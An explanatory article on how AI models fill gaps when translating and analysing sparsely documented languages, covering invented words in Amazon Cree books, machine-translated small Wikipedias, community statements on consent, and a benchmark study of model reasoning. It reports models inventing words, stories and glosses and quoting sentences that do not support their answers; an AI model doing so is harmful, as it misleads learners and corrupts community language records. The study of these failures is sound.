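# Marking guesses when AI models translate and analyse sparsely documented languages

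## Sparsely documented languages and the gaps in their records

A sparsely documented language has too little written and recorded evidence to answer many ordinary questions about its words and grammar. Its *record* may consist of a short dictionary, a partial grammar, a few texts and some recordings, left by linguists, missionaries, teachers and speakers. People now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to translate into such languages and to analyse sentences in them. These tasks often require a word, form, meaning or rule that is missing from the record. A model can leave this *gap* open or fill it with a guess. *Marking* means showing the reader which parts of an output are guesses and the model's confidence in each, because an *unmarked guess* looks the same as a documented word.

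### What a record contains

Glottolog, an online catalogue of the world's languages, sorts 7,902 of them by the fullest grammatical description that anyone has written.

| Fullest description | Languages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of more than 300 pages | 2,001 | 25% |
| Shorter grammar | 985 | 12% |
| Grammar sketch | 1,972 | 25% |
| Dictionary, text, or study of the sounds or of one feature | 1,048 | 13% |
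| Wordlist or less | 1,896 | 24% |

More than a third of languages lack even a grammar sketch, which is a short outline of the sounds, main word endings and basic sentence types. Glottolog's ranking places any grammar above any dictionary, so a language in the top row can still have a poor dictionary or none. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026), an index of resources for 8,168 languages, lists at least one dictionary for 2,916 of them, or 36%.

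A source can also exist but be hard to access. Tuscarora, an Iroquoian language of New York State and Ontario, has vocabularies, texts and a manuscript dictionary from the nineteenth century. Rudes reports in *Early Vocabularies and Dictionary Development* that until recently these papers were in archives where mainly outside scholars could use them.

New records are often small even when the fieldwork is careful. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a project on 42 minority language varieties of Bangladesh. Speakers heard prompts in Bengali, the national language, and answered in their own. The template had 475 words, 887 sentences and 862 lines for dialogues, stories and short talks. Teams spent about three days recording each language and one day having a second speaker check whether the material was accurate and natural. The typical result is about 2,000 entries and between one and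 six hours of audio. The record for Rengmitcha, which has about six remaining speakers, all over 60, contains 1,727 entries and 125 minutes of audio.

That is a lot to get from six people, but it still leaves many gaps. The word list has 112 verbs, but the template covers the persons and tenses of only five. Anyone who needs the past tense of another verb must work it out from the pattern or happen to find it in the dialogue. If the designers left a word off the list, such as the name of a local tree, it is missing for all 42 varieties unless a speaker happened to use it.

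Even full grammars have gaps. *Overlooked Data in Typological Databases* (Lesage, Haynie and colleagues, 2022) examines these gaps using Grambank, a database of grammatical facts about 2,467 language varieties. Grambank's coders read the most comprehensive grammar available for each language and answered 195 questions, such as whether the language has definite articles. Of 441,663 answers, 74,540 were "unclear", about one in six. Including the questions that coders left blank brings the share close to the 24% reported for the published database in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025). Suruí, a South American language, is an extreme case, with 180 of its 195 values missing according to *Linguistics from a topological viewpoint* (2024).

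Grammar writers tend to cover negation well and comparison badly, so a translator is more likely to find out how to say "this house is not big" than "this house is bigger than that one". Lesage and colleagues suggest that this is partly because speakers of some languages express the comparison as "this house is big, that house is small", which grammar writers do not always see as grammar worth describing.

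Coders sometimes had to decide what to enter when a grammar did not mention a feature. They attached the comment "not mentioned" to 55,331 answers, and in some of these cases they entered "no", reasoning that the grammar's author would have mentioned the feature if the language had it. They may usually have been right, but anyone who reads the "no" without the comment won't know that it was a coder's inference and not a grammarian's statement.

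### Endangered, low-resource and sparsely documented

Two other labels turn up constantly in this research, and neither means "sparsely documented".

Whether a language is endangered depends on its speakers. *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) lists degrees of endangerment, from languages that no children speak, to those that only elders speak, to those whose last speakers know them partially and seldom use them. By Glottolog's count, only about a third of languages are not endangered.

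"Low-resource" comes from computing and roughly means short of data for building and testing language software. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 papers on such languages and found little agreement on the definition. Some authors meant a lack of labelled data, while others meant a lack of speakers or experts, or the language's absence from existing software. Massoud and Ahmadi found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to over a billion.

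Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, discuss Bengali as a low-resource language, although it has about 285 million speakers, more than 1,400 years of literature and roughly 30 billion tokens (the pieces of words that models read) in a single training collection. *A Unified Denoising and Adaptation Framework for Self-Supervised Bengali Dialectal ASR* (2025) calls the classification paradoxical and traces it to a shortage of annotated data for training software. That shortage is a real problem for people who build Bengali tools, but when a model lacks a Bengali word, a dictionary, a novel or a speaker can probably supply it. For many of the languages in Rashid's collection, which come from the same country, there may be nothing further to look up.

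A paper on "low-resource translation" may concern a well-documented language that the model has not seen enough of. In the sample that Nigatu and colleagues examined, the most studied languages were Swahili and Telugu, each with tens of millions of speakers. A method that works for such languages may rely on texts, dictionaries and native-speaker checkers that a sparsely documented language does not have, so the published results may not apply to it.

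Endangerment and scarce resources are only loosely related. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers but ranks higher for digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000. Irish is endangered, yet Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, credit state investment with giving it substantial digital infrastructure. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, objects to treating "endangered" and "low-resourced" as equivalents because researchers who lack data for a healthy language can usually go and gather it, while an endangered language brings harder problems. Tuscarora had fewer than a handful of fluent speakers when Rudes wrote, but it had a published dictionary and a volume of texts, more than many thriving languages have. Endangerment matters for marking guesses mainly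 because it leaves fewer people who can say whether a guess is right.

### Reading an interlinear gloss

Linguists often publish sentences from sparsely documented languages with an *interlinear gloss*, a line under the sentence that gives the meaning or function of each part of each word. *Can we teach language models to gloss endangered languages?* (Ginn, Hulden and Palmer, 2024) reproduces an example from the linguist Andrew Cowell in Arapaho, an Algonquian language of the western United States.

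| | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | nuhu' | tih-'eeneti-3i' | heneenei3oobei-3i' |
| Gloss | this | when.PAST-speak-3PL | IC.tell.the.truth-3PL |

The translation is "When they speak, they tell the truth." Hyphens divide each word into parts, and each part has a gloss in the line below. In the second word, *tih-* means "when" and marks past time, *'eeneti* means "speak", and *-3i'* means "they", abbreviated 3PL for third person plural. The 3 inside the Arapaho words is a letter, pronounced like the *th* in "think". Lower-case glosses are translations, while those in capitals name grammatical functions. IC stands for "initial change", which alters the beginning of the verb.

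The gloss contains information that the translation leaves out. The Arapaho includes a "this" that is missing from the English, and its past marker is not reflected in "speak". Each split within a word and each label is a separate claim about the language, so a model can guess at half a dozen points in one short sentence. It may also have very few examples to learn from. The collection that Ginn and colleagues used for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, has 147 glossed sentences.

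### Attested, inferred and invented

An item is *attested* if it appears in a source that someone can cite. It is *inferred* if no source contains it but it is derived from attested material by a stated step. It is *invented* if it is neither attested nor derived from attested material by a step that can be stated.

The example here is a made-up language, Velmari. Its whole record is a dictionary of 900 words, a 30-page grammar sketch and four short stories. Its verbs never change form and its word order matches English, so only the words themselves are uncertain. Someone asks a model to translate "Grandmother weaves baskets from willow", and the model outputs *Sona tiru kelamti ba orsel*.

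| English | Velmari (made up) | What the record holds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | *sona* | Dictionary entry | Attested |
| weaves | *tiru* | Dictionary entry | Attested |
| baskets | *kelamti* | Entry for *kelam*, "basket"; plural suffix *-ti* on eleven other nouns | Inferred |
| from | *ba* | Dictionary entry | Attested |
| willow | *orsel* | Nothing | Invented |

A reader who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell *orsel* from *sona*. The two guesses also differ a good deal in the evidence for them. For *kelamti*, the model can name the noun, the suffix and the eleven precedents, all of which a reader can inspect. A reader has no evidence to inspect for *orsel*. If a related language had a recorded word for willow and the model had adjusted its sounds by a known correspondence between the two languages, the result would count as inferred, though on weaker evidence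 than the plural.

The labels apply to meanings and rules as well as to forms. If one of the Velmari stories contains a small word *mu* that neither the dictionary nor the sketch explains, the form is attested, but any gloss a model writes under it is a guess.

None of this settles whether an item is correct. Inference by a recorded rule can give a right or a wrong form. In English, adding *-s* to "cup" gives the right plural, but adding *-es* to "ox", on the model of "box", gives a wrong one. Attested items can be wrong as well. In 1701 the surveyor John Lawson wrote down a list of Tuscarora words, which Rudes later compared with the speech of living speakers. Lawson had swapped the words for 100 and 1,000 and entered the word for beaver as "otter". His word for "hat" matches the modern word for mushroom, and Rudes puts it among the cases where a collector asked for a word that did not exist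 and the speaker may have made something up. Language Log's *Anthropological sign translation errors* (2008) describes an 1870s census of a village of the Carrier people, in Canada, in which priests entered the Carrier word for "widow" as the name of several women.

Modern databases also contain errors. *From MTEB to MTOB* (2024) cites a comparison of Grambank with the World Atlas of Language Structures, an older database of the same kind. Across six grammatical features, the two agreed on average about 69% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, at least one of them is presumably wrong, even though each entry has a source.

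Inferences are sometimes confirmed later. J.N.B. Hewitt, a Tuscarora who recorded the language in the late 1800s, consistently wrote the last two sounds of one suffix in the reverse of their modern order. Rudes inferred that a sound change had not affected the suffix in the speech of that time. Then, on a walk in the woods, he asked a group of speakers for the name of wild sarsaparilla, and one elderly woman pronounced the suffix in Hewitt's order.

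Rudes's experience also shows that living speakers are not an infallible check. Tuscarora speakers no longer use Lawson's words for "nine", "pot" and "yesterday", but related languages have matching words, so Lawson almost certainly heard them correctly. A word that nobody recognises may be an error or a real word that has dropped out of use.

### Calibration

Readers need to know how likely an item with a label such as "inferred" is to be right, so a model can attach a confidence figure, such as 70% for *kelamti*. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of ten answers given at 70%, about seven should be right. If only four are, the model looks overconfident, though ten answers are too few to be certain.

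A model's calibration can only be judged over many answers, because a single answer, such as *kelamti*, is either right or wrong. Good calibration does not require much knowledge of the language. A model that gives every word it invents a 10% chance of being right, and gets one in ten right, is perfectly calibrated on those words. Its translations would be poor, but readers would know which words to leave out of a lesson or a dictionary.

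Only someone who knows the language can count how many answers were right. Readers soon notice a wrong form in a language with millions of speakers. But when only a few elderly speakers remain, most readers are learners or outsiders who cannot tell an invented word from a rare or forgotten one, so errors can spread into lessons and word lists before anyone who could catch them sees them.

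## Harm to language records and what communities ask for

Speakers have already found wrong and invented words in books, government leaflets and Wikipedia articles. The evidence that AI caused these errors is good in some cases and thin in others, though people often blame it for all of them. People noticed the errors partly because most of the languages involved are better documented than those with only a wordlist. Plains Cree, for example, has dictionaries and a close circle of teachers, and Greenlandic is an official language.

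### Language books sold on Amazon

In autumn 2024, Amazon listed near-identical books of the most common words in Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot, priced at 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each. APTN News reporters showed a sample of the Plains Cree adjectives volume to Kevin Lewis, who teaches the language (*Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*). He noticed within seconds that something was wrong, and he judged most of the words mistranslated or made up. The book translated *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and he did not recognise *kostaw* as a word. He also said that adjectives, the subject of the book, do not fully exist in Cree.

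Antti Arppe, a linguist at the University of Alberta, checked the first entries for verbs and nouns in the same series. In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* (2024), he reports that five of eight verbs and three of seven nouns were entirely wrong.

| Entry | Meaning in the book | Meaning in Plains Cree |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *miyo* | do | good, well |
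| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
| *nâpêw* | man | man |

All five are real Cree words, but four of the meanings are invented, so a program that only checked whether each word appears in a Cree dictionary would accept the whole table.

AI use is strongly suspected in these books but not proven. APTN's reporters ran the introduction through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100% AI-generated, though the reporters caution that such tools can be wrong. They found no trace of the supposed author, Thomas Bear, and the book's ISBN was not registered. Arppe asked the free version of ChatGPT for common Cree verbs and got a similar mixture of real words and Cree-looking strings. The answers also contradicted each other, with *pākwāhk* translated as "to run" in one list and "to play" in another. This shows that a chatbot could have produced the books.

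One buyer was Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin (also known as Ojibwe) for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario. She ordered one of the books for her collection and told Anishinabek News, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, that it looked like a good resource at first glance but was full of wrong translations. A beginner would not have known the translations were wrong. Lewis also worries about beginners, although APTN's reporters give no example of one who learned false words from the books.

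The Abenaki case is similar, but the published evidence is thinner. Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?* summarises a December 2024 Montreal Gazette story about Abenaki how-to books on Amazon that contained wrong translations and words that were not Abenaki. Members of the Abenaki First Nation found the books demeaning to learners. The magazine calls the books AI-generated but doesn't say how anyone established this.

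Amazon removed the Cree adjectives book and several others after APTN's reporters contacted the company. Similar titles stayed on sale, and the Ojibwe series came back under new listings. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, but a disclosure about a whole book would not help a reader separate *nâpêw* from *amisk*.

AI-written books are still being sold. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon with at least half their text generated by AI. That figure is for self-published books in general. For Indigenous languages, CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) describes AI-generated dictionaries, elders' teachings and histories circulating online.

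### Disaster-relief texts in Alaska

In September 2022 the remnants of Typhoon Merbok flooded Alaska's west coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a California company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions for claiming aid into Central Yup'ik, which has about 10,000 speakers, and Iñupiaq, which has about 3,000.

*Lost in translation* (2023), a report by KYUK, the public radio station in Bethel, Alaska, describes nonsensical translations from English. The station's translator, Julia Jimmie, found the Yup'ik texts incorrect, and speakers of neighbouring varieties could not follow them either. One document had a sentence about a dog running away from a curtain where the English had "State News Desk". A brochure supposedly in Iñupiaq used the characters of Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, and at least two Inuktitut speakers there could not understand it.

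In June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit, issued a joint statement with Aidan Pine, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026). It cites KYUK's report and lists the Alaskan texts, "believed to be AI-translated", as an example of fabricated information.

But KYUK's report does not mention AI, and it explains the Yup'ik texts differently. The linguist Gary Holton recognised whole phrases from a collection of folklore recorded in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023) reports that he searched an online copy of the collection and got "hit after hit". The dates also make a chatbot an unlikely source, because congressional staff received the faulty Iñupiaq text in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.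 Some other program may have shuffled the phrases or produced the brochure, and the company's chief executive did not explain the errors when reporters asked. On the published evidence, though, the Yup'ik texts were copied, and nobody has shown that AI was involved.

These documents are still a useful warning for anyone who wants to trace a model's words to sources. A reader could have found a page reference for phrase after phrase, but the documents were meaningless because the phrases came from a different variety and had nothing to do with disaster aid. A source for a form is little use without a source for its meaning in the right language. A searchable record did make the copying easy to expose. Holton told High Country News, in *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services*, that it took him less than 30 seconds.

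People disagree about how much practical harm the errors did. A FEMA spokesperson told Thiessen that nobody was denied aid because of them, and Holton noted that many residents are bilingual and can struggle through the English. Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former assistant secretary of Indian Affairs, told KYUK that the government was denying people services when they needed them. It is clearer that the errors were offensive, since Sweeney's mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language and the government was now handing out gibberish labelled as that language.

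The company refunded $3,385 for the two languages. The Department of Homeland Security's civil rights office then opened an investigation (KYUK, *FEMA under civil rights investigation*, 2023). FEMA told High Country News that it now hires only Alaska-based vendors for Alaska Native languages and requires a second review of every translation (*Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?*).

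AI did become a concern after another storm, Typhoon Halong, in October 2025. Prisma International, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators, advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company in Alaska. Translators were worried about what might happen, and High Country News reports no faulty text from Prisma.

### Small Wikipedias

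The evidence of machine-made text is much better for Wikipedia. Jacob Judah's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025) investigates the site's smaller language editions. It begins with Kenneth Wehr, a German student of Greenlandic who took over the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier and first deleted almost everything in it.

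On 12 September 2025 a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia, for reasons set out in the decision reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025). Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the nonsense came from experimental translation programs and, more recently, from tools such as Google Translate. A single active administrator had to find and delete it. The committee member also cited the risk of harm to the language and an apparently negative attitude towards the project in Greenland.

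Judah also audited the Inuktitut edition and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60% of articles were uncorrected machine translations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the audit counted longer pages with any machine-translated passage, while the volunteers were estimating whole articles that nobody had corrected. The volunteers know their editions well, but their estimate is rough. Even if the true share is half what they think, a reader who opens a few articles is likely to find an uncorrected machine translation.

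A small Wikipedia can avoid machine translation, however. Judah describes the edition in Inari Saami, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, as a success. Fluent speakers copy-edit its articles, and the community treats the edition as part of its effort to revive the language. The Greenlandic edition failed, although Greenlandic has over a hundred times as many speakers. The number of speakers seems to matter less than whether some of them want the project and check what goes into it.

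### The feedback loop

Many linguists fear that errors like these will feed on themselves. The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

1. A model writes false text. Testers have seen this directly, as in Arppe's Cree lists, although the published tests are mostly small.
2. Someone publishes the text. The Greenlandic decision and the Inuktitut audit are good evidence of this. The Amazon books probably belong here too.
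3. A developer collects the page as training data. Developers routinely train models on large crawls of the web, including Wikipedia. But the makers of the leading models do not publish lists of the pages they keep, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a particular article got in.
4. The next model learns the false words and repeats them. For Greenlandic, Inuktitut and Cree, this step rests on argument.

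The argument for the last step is mostly about proportions. A thousand bad pages make little difference among billions of good ones in English, but they could easily be the majority in a language with a few hundred pages online, where a model has no other large body of text to correct them. Developers may also consider false text especially useful when it appears in an encyclopedia article, which seems more reliable than a forum post.

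The loop's effect may be limited. Developers filter their training data, which may remove some of the worst pages. A model may also have a Bible translation or a grammar to learn from. Wikipedia's administrators delete pages, as Wehr did. A model that produces bad Greenlandic may also have seen too little of the language. In that case, removing the false pages would leave it with even less text and might not help much.

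Researchers could settle much of this by training two small models on the same text, adding the suspect pages to only one, and having both translate the same sentences. Speakers would then count the invented words in each output. A known error such as *amisk* for "time" would be good evidence that the pages had influenced a model, since a model is unlikely to produce it otherwise.

False words can also spread through lessons and word lists, without a second model. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist who built a translation tool for his own tribe's language, Owens Valley Paiute, told Smithsonian magazine that misinformation spreads easily in such languages and "people start saying things wrong". This seems very plausible where learners outnumber speakers, but it too is still a fear, with no documented example of a community adopting a false word.

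### The June 2026 statement

The Council and the Project wrote their statement with an engineer's help and contributions from language workers in several countries. They address both companies and the communities that companies approach. The first harm they list is fabricated information, which they argue does disproportionate damage where few fluent speakers remain. They also object to exaggerated claims, such as when a company demonstrates a tool in English without saying that it works much less well in the community's language.

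A large part of the statement concerns consent. One example is a set of text-to-speech systems that Meta built for four Indigenous languages of Canada. According to the statement, Meta used recordings scraped from a religious publisher, apparently against the publisher's terms, and released the systems without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. Anyone can reuse the systems because Meta released them openly. The complaint about consent would apply even if the synthetic speech were perfect.

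The statement refers companies to several sets of principles for data. OCAP, which comes from First Nations in Canada, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under it, a First Nation collectively owns information about its people, controls how others collect and use it, can access it wherever it is, and can physically hold it. CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under a third set, FAIR, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR can conflict with the other two, because a recording that anyone can find and reuse is harder for a community to control.

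The organisations turn these principles into ten questions for technology companies. Several bear directly on guessing:

- How does the company obtain free, prior and informed consent, and does it keep doing so after the project starts?
- Do qualified speakers review a model before release, and how does the company know that they have the authority to verify their community's language?
- What stops the company from releasing a model that performs badly in an Indigenous language?

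The organisations want the community to choose who settles questions about its language. Hiring a fluent speaker is not enough, because speakers may disagree about a word or come from places that use different forms.

The question about bad models is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A company can hold back a Cree translator, but a chatbot trained on the whole web will produce Cree-like text even if nobody planned for it. To meet the request, the developer would have to test the chatbot in Cree and, if it did badly, train it to decline. The statement doesn't specify what score would be good enough.

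In their ten questions, the organisations do not ask companies to mark their models' guesses. This may be because the organisations want weak models kept from the public altogether. A developer who uses marking to justify releasing a model early would not be giving them what they asked for.

The organisations' advice to communities could also make gaps more common, at least for outside models. They suggest protecting online language data from scraping and restricting public access to some or all of it. If many communities do so, the public record of their languages will shrink, and a general model will have less data to draw on when someone asks it for a word. That is a good reason for the model to say that it does not know, but not for communities to hand over their data.

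### Speakers who want the tools

Many speakers want AI tools, even in Greenland, whose Wikipedia closed partly because of machine translation. The law there requires government texts in both Danish and Greenlandic, so translation is a large and constant expense. The newspaper Sermitsiaq commissioned its own AI translator, and Masaana Egede of the newspaper told Polar Journal that he was happy with it (*Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world*, 2024). The newspaper still employed all its translators.

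AI translation endangers the Greenlandic record mainly when it produces text in Greenlandic. Polar Journal reports that when Greenland's broadcaster KNR tried ChatGPT, its editor-in-chief was impressed by how well the program translated Greenlandic into Danish. Most of the faults appeared when it wrote Greenlandic. A bad Danish translation can mislead its reader, but it does not add false words to the Greenlandic record.

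Some Indigenous developers limit what their tools can produce. Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe roboticist, built the Skobot, a small talking robot that helps children learn Anishinaabemowin. When a child asks how to say something, the software picks a recording of a real child's voice, so it can choose the wrong recording but cannot make up a word. Smithsonian magazine reports that Boyer's team turns down individual buyers because it wants children to use the robots alongside classes and human teachers.

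Jacqueline Brixey, who built a Choctaw chatbot from a collection of animal stories, thinks ChatGPT could become good at Choctaw. She says its Choctaw is currently ungrammatical and that it invents stories and attributes them to the tribe. Michael Running Wolf, a former Amazon engineer who now builds language-learning tools, says AI is "like a pencil", useful but unable to save a language (Maracle, 2024, *How AI can help Indigenous language revitalization*). He also wants communities to own their data. These developers share many of the worries in the June statement, and they differ from the large companies mainly over who builds the tools and decides how people use them.

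### Does marking answer the concerns?

Marking guesses does not address consent or ownership. If a company trained a model on recordings it took without permission, it would still have taken them even if the model labelled every inferred word and gave perfectly calibrated confidence figures. Marking also does not give tribes the right to refuse such uses, which Morgan Gray, a Chickasaw policy analyst, told High Country News they need even when the outsider's motives are good.

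Marking guesses is not a substitute for consent, but consent does not ensure accuracy. A community can own a model, approve every text in its training data and still get an invented word for "willow". In *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages* (2025), Annie Rosenthal, who reported on AI translation after Typhoon Halong, described two separate groups of concerns to KYUK: whether a translation is accurate and respectful, and who controls the knowledge behind it. Marking can help with part of the first group and very little of the second.

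| Concern | What marking can do |
|---|---|
| A learner takes an invented word for a real one | Warn the learner, if the marks are still there |
| A seller passes off model output as an expert's work | Very little, since the seller can delete the marks |
| False text enters later training data | Help developers filter it out, if the marks survive copying |
| A company exaggerates what its tool can do | Show how much of the output is guesswork |
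| A developer uses recordings without consent | Nothing by itself, though tracing may reveal whose material it used |
| Outsiders own the model and keep the profits | Nothing |

Marking therefore works best for people who want to get the language right, unlike the unidentified person behind Thomas Bear. A teacher preparing a lesson or a volunteer writing a Wikipedia article could leave out the guesses or check them with a speaker.

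Tracing words to their sources can both support and undermine a community's ownership of its language. If a model can identify the recording behind a word, the speaker's family may discover a use they never agreed to and ask the developer to stop. Brixey and Boyer already let participants withdraw their recordings, which is only practical if someone knows where the recordings went. But a source can also be private. Coleman's tribe tells certain stories only in winter, and a tool that displayed a passage from one as evidence for a verb ending would break that rule if it did so outside winter. A citation could name the story without quoting it, but the community should decide whether to allow even that.

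## How models fill gaps in translation and grammatical analysis

A person who looks up "willow" in the Velmari dictionary finds no entry and knows that the word is missing. A language model doesn't look words up. It repeatedly chooses a likely next piece of text, and some piece is always more likely than the others, so nothing in the process makes it stop at a gap. Developers can train a model to decline, and some models do, but otherwise it will guess. The guess may come from its memory of the language, from English grammar, from patterns common across languages, or from real roots and endings in a new combination. These sources are not equally reliable, so it helps to know which one a model has used.

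### Testing where an answer comes from

The most careful evidence about grammar comes from Zhang, Aycock and Miyao's *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026). They showed models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, then asked one question about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. They covered 195 languages and took the correct answers from Grambank. They tested Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, two mid-sized models that anyone can download, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI.

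Most of the tests used 22 questions that a patient reader could answer from the sentences alone. But a model could also get the right answer by recognising the language and remembering it, so Zhang and colleagues changed the input in four ways. The *pivot language* in the table is the well-known language of the translations, normally English.

| Change | What the model sees | What should happen if it analyses the sentences |
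|---|---|---|
| Translations removed | Only the sentences in the unnamed language | It does worse |
| Pairs shuffled | Each sentence next to the translation of a different one | It does worse |
| Text enciphered | The usual pairs, with other letters in place of the language's own | It does nearly as well |
| Pivot swapped | Enciphered sentences with translations in Japanese, say, instead of English | It gives much the same answers |

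The models failed all four tests to some degree.

### Answering from memory

With unenciphered text, the two open models correctly answered almost the same share of the 22 questions, across all the languages, whether the translations were right, wrong or absent.

| Input | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The language's name and no sentences | about 75% | about 73% |
| 128 sentences with their translations | 80.7% | 78.8% |
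| 128 sentences without translations | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| 128 sentences with shuffled translations | 80.1% | 78.7% |

A program that ignored the language and always gave the most common answer in Grambank would score 60.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% when given only the language's name, and showing it sentences as well never raised its score by more than about a point.

The likely explanation is that the models recognised most of the languages. Given 16 sentence pairs, Qwen3.6 correctly named 59% of the languages, Gemma 4 named 66% and GPT-5.6 Luna named 80%. They often named the language while answering a grammar question. When asked whether a language has postpositions (words like "ago" in "two years ago", which follow their noun), Qwen3.6 wrote that the language was Estonian and explained how Estonian postpositions work. It had used the sentences mainly to identify the language, then relied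 on what it remembered about Estonian.

A model's memory can be a useful source. A model trained on a lot of Estonian text probably contains more information about the language than anyone could learn from 16 sentences. But readers get no source for facts recalled from memory, and those facts may conflict with a dictionary the user has supplied.

Recognising a language also takes much less knowledge than writing it. At least one of the three models recognised the language as Plains Cree, or simply as Cree, but it may still write it badly. An older ChatGPT, for example, gave Arppe faulty lists of Cree verbs.

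A model may also use partial knowledge. For the languages that Gemma 4 could not name, seeing sentences still raised its score by 7.1 points over seeing the name alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the text may have revealed the language's family or region. If so, some of the answers were about related languages. Relying on relatives would often work for word order, which related languages tend to share, but would be riskier for a particular word or ending.

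### Quoted evidence that does not support the answer

The models usually quoted sentences to support their answers. With correct translations, 79% of Gemma 4's answers, 86% of Qwen3.6's and 92% of GPT-5.6 Luna's included at least one quotation. With shuffled translations, the shares were slightly higher, at 80%, 89% and 94%.

About 0.2% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers, 3.5% of Gemma 4's and 33% of Qwen3.6's mentioned that the translations were wrong. Even Qwen3.6 was about as accurate with the shuffled pairs as with the matched ones, which again suggests that its answers came from something other than the pairs.

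One of the shuffled sets was in Mískito, a language of Nicaragua and Honduras, and the question was whether its nouns have plural marking. Gemma 4 glossed *niks munia* as "issues", a word that appeared in the English sentence beside it. But the Mískito line came from a recipe and meant "The ingredients needed include: 1 kg potatoes" and so on. *Niks munia* was part of the ingredient list and does not mean "issues". When the pairs matched, the model glossed "issues" as *aisan nani*.

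Gemma 4 answered correctly about plurals but invented the gloss. Checking only the answer would not have revealed the error, and neither would searching the Mískito text for *niks munia*, which does appear there. Someone could then have copied the false gloss into a word list with a sentence number attached.

Users don't normally shuffle their data, so this experiment exaggerates how often quoted pairs will be mismatched. But old collections contain misaligned lines and loose translations, and a model that rarely notices when every pair is wrong will probably miss occasional bad pairs too.

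### Borrowing the grammar of the pivot language

To stop the models from relying on memory, Zhang and colleagues disguised the 127 Latin-script languages that their cipher could handle. The cipher replaced letters and accents separately, drawing on a pool shared by all the languages. Scrambling each language's own alphabet would have left the language too easy to recognise, because a text with *ą*, *ć* and *ł* is probably Polish whatever order the letters are in. The cipher kept vowels as vowels and consonants as consonants, so the result still looked like a language. The open models then recognised at most one of the 127, and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised four or five.

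Accuracy fell sharply, with Gemma 4 dropping from 79.8% to 64.6% on languages that at least one model had recognised before. Part of this drop was a side effect of the cipher, which breaks text into more pieces, and more unusual ones, since Gemma 4 also lost about 8 points on languages that no model had recognised.

With 128 enciphered pairs, the translations now seemed to matter, since removing them lowered Gemma 4's score by 4.3 points and shuffling them lowered it by 5.3. These drops are what we would expect if the model had started to analyse the sentences, and anyone who tested it only with English would probably have concluded that it had.

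Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with translations in 14 other languages, leaving the enciphered sentences unchanged. Translations generally helped when the unknown language shared the grammar of the translation language and hurt when it did not. With translations in Japanese, a verb-final language, Gemma 4 misclassified 74% of the languages that don't normally put the verb last as verb-final. Without any translations, it misclassified only 15% of them this way.

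In Hausa, for example, "three months" is *watanni uku*, literally "months three". Given ordinary text, Qwen3.6 recognised Hausa and answered correctly that numerals follow the noun. When the Hausa was enciphered, it still matched each word with the right English counterpart. But it then answered that numerals come first, as they do in English, even though the numeral came second in the phrase it had just analysed.

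Across all the pivots, adding translations made Gemma 4 about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the pivot's answer, and Qwen3.6 about 14 points more likely. Neither model became more likely to choose an answer because it was correct. The effect was much stronger for word order than for endings. Where the two languages differed in word order, Gemma 4 gave the pivot's order in 44% of its answers without translations and 65% with them. For endings, such as plural and tense marking, the share rose only from 43% to 47%.

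Copying from English is often hard to detect, because English and the unknown language have the same answer on 62% of the questions. Velmari also has the same word order as English, so a model that simply copied English would put every Velmari sentence in the right order. To check for copying, a user could supply the same sentences with translations in a language of a different type and see whether the analysis changes.

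### Falling back on the commonest answer

There were 24 languages that none of the three models recognised, even without a cipher. They include Burushaski, spoken in northern Pakistan, and Central Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Of the languages in the study, these 24 are the most similar to those that most need documentation, although several have many speakers and all have a description that Grambank's coders could use.

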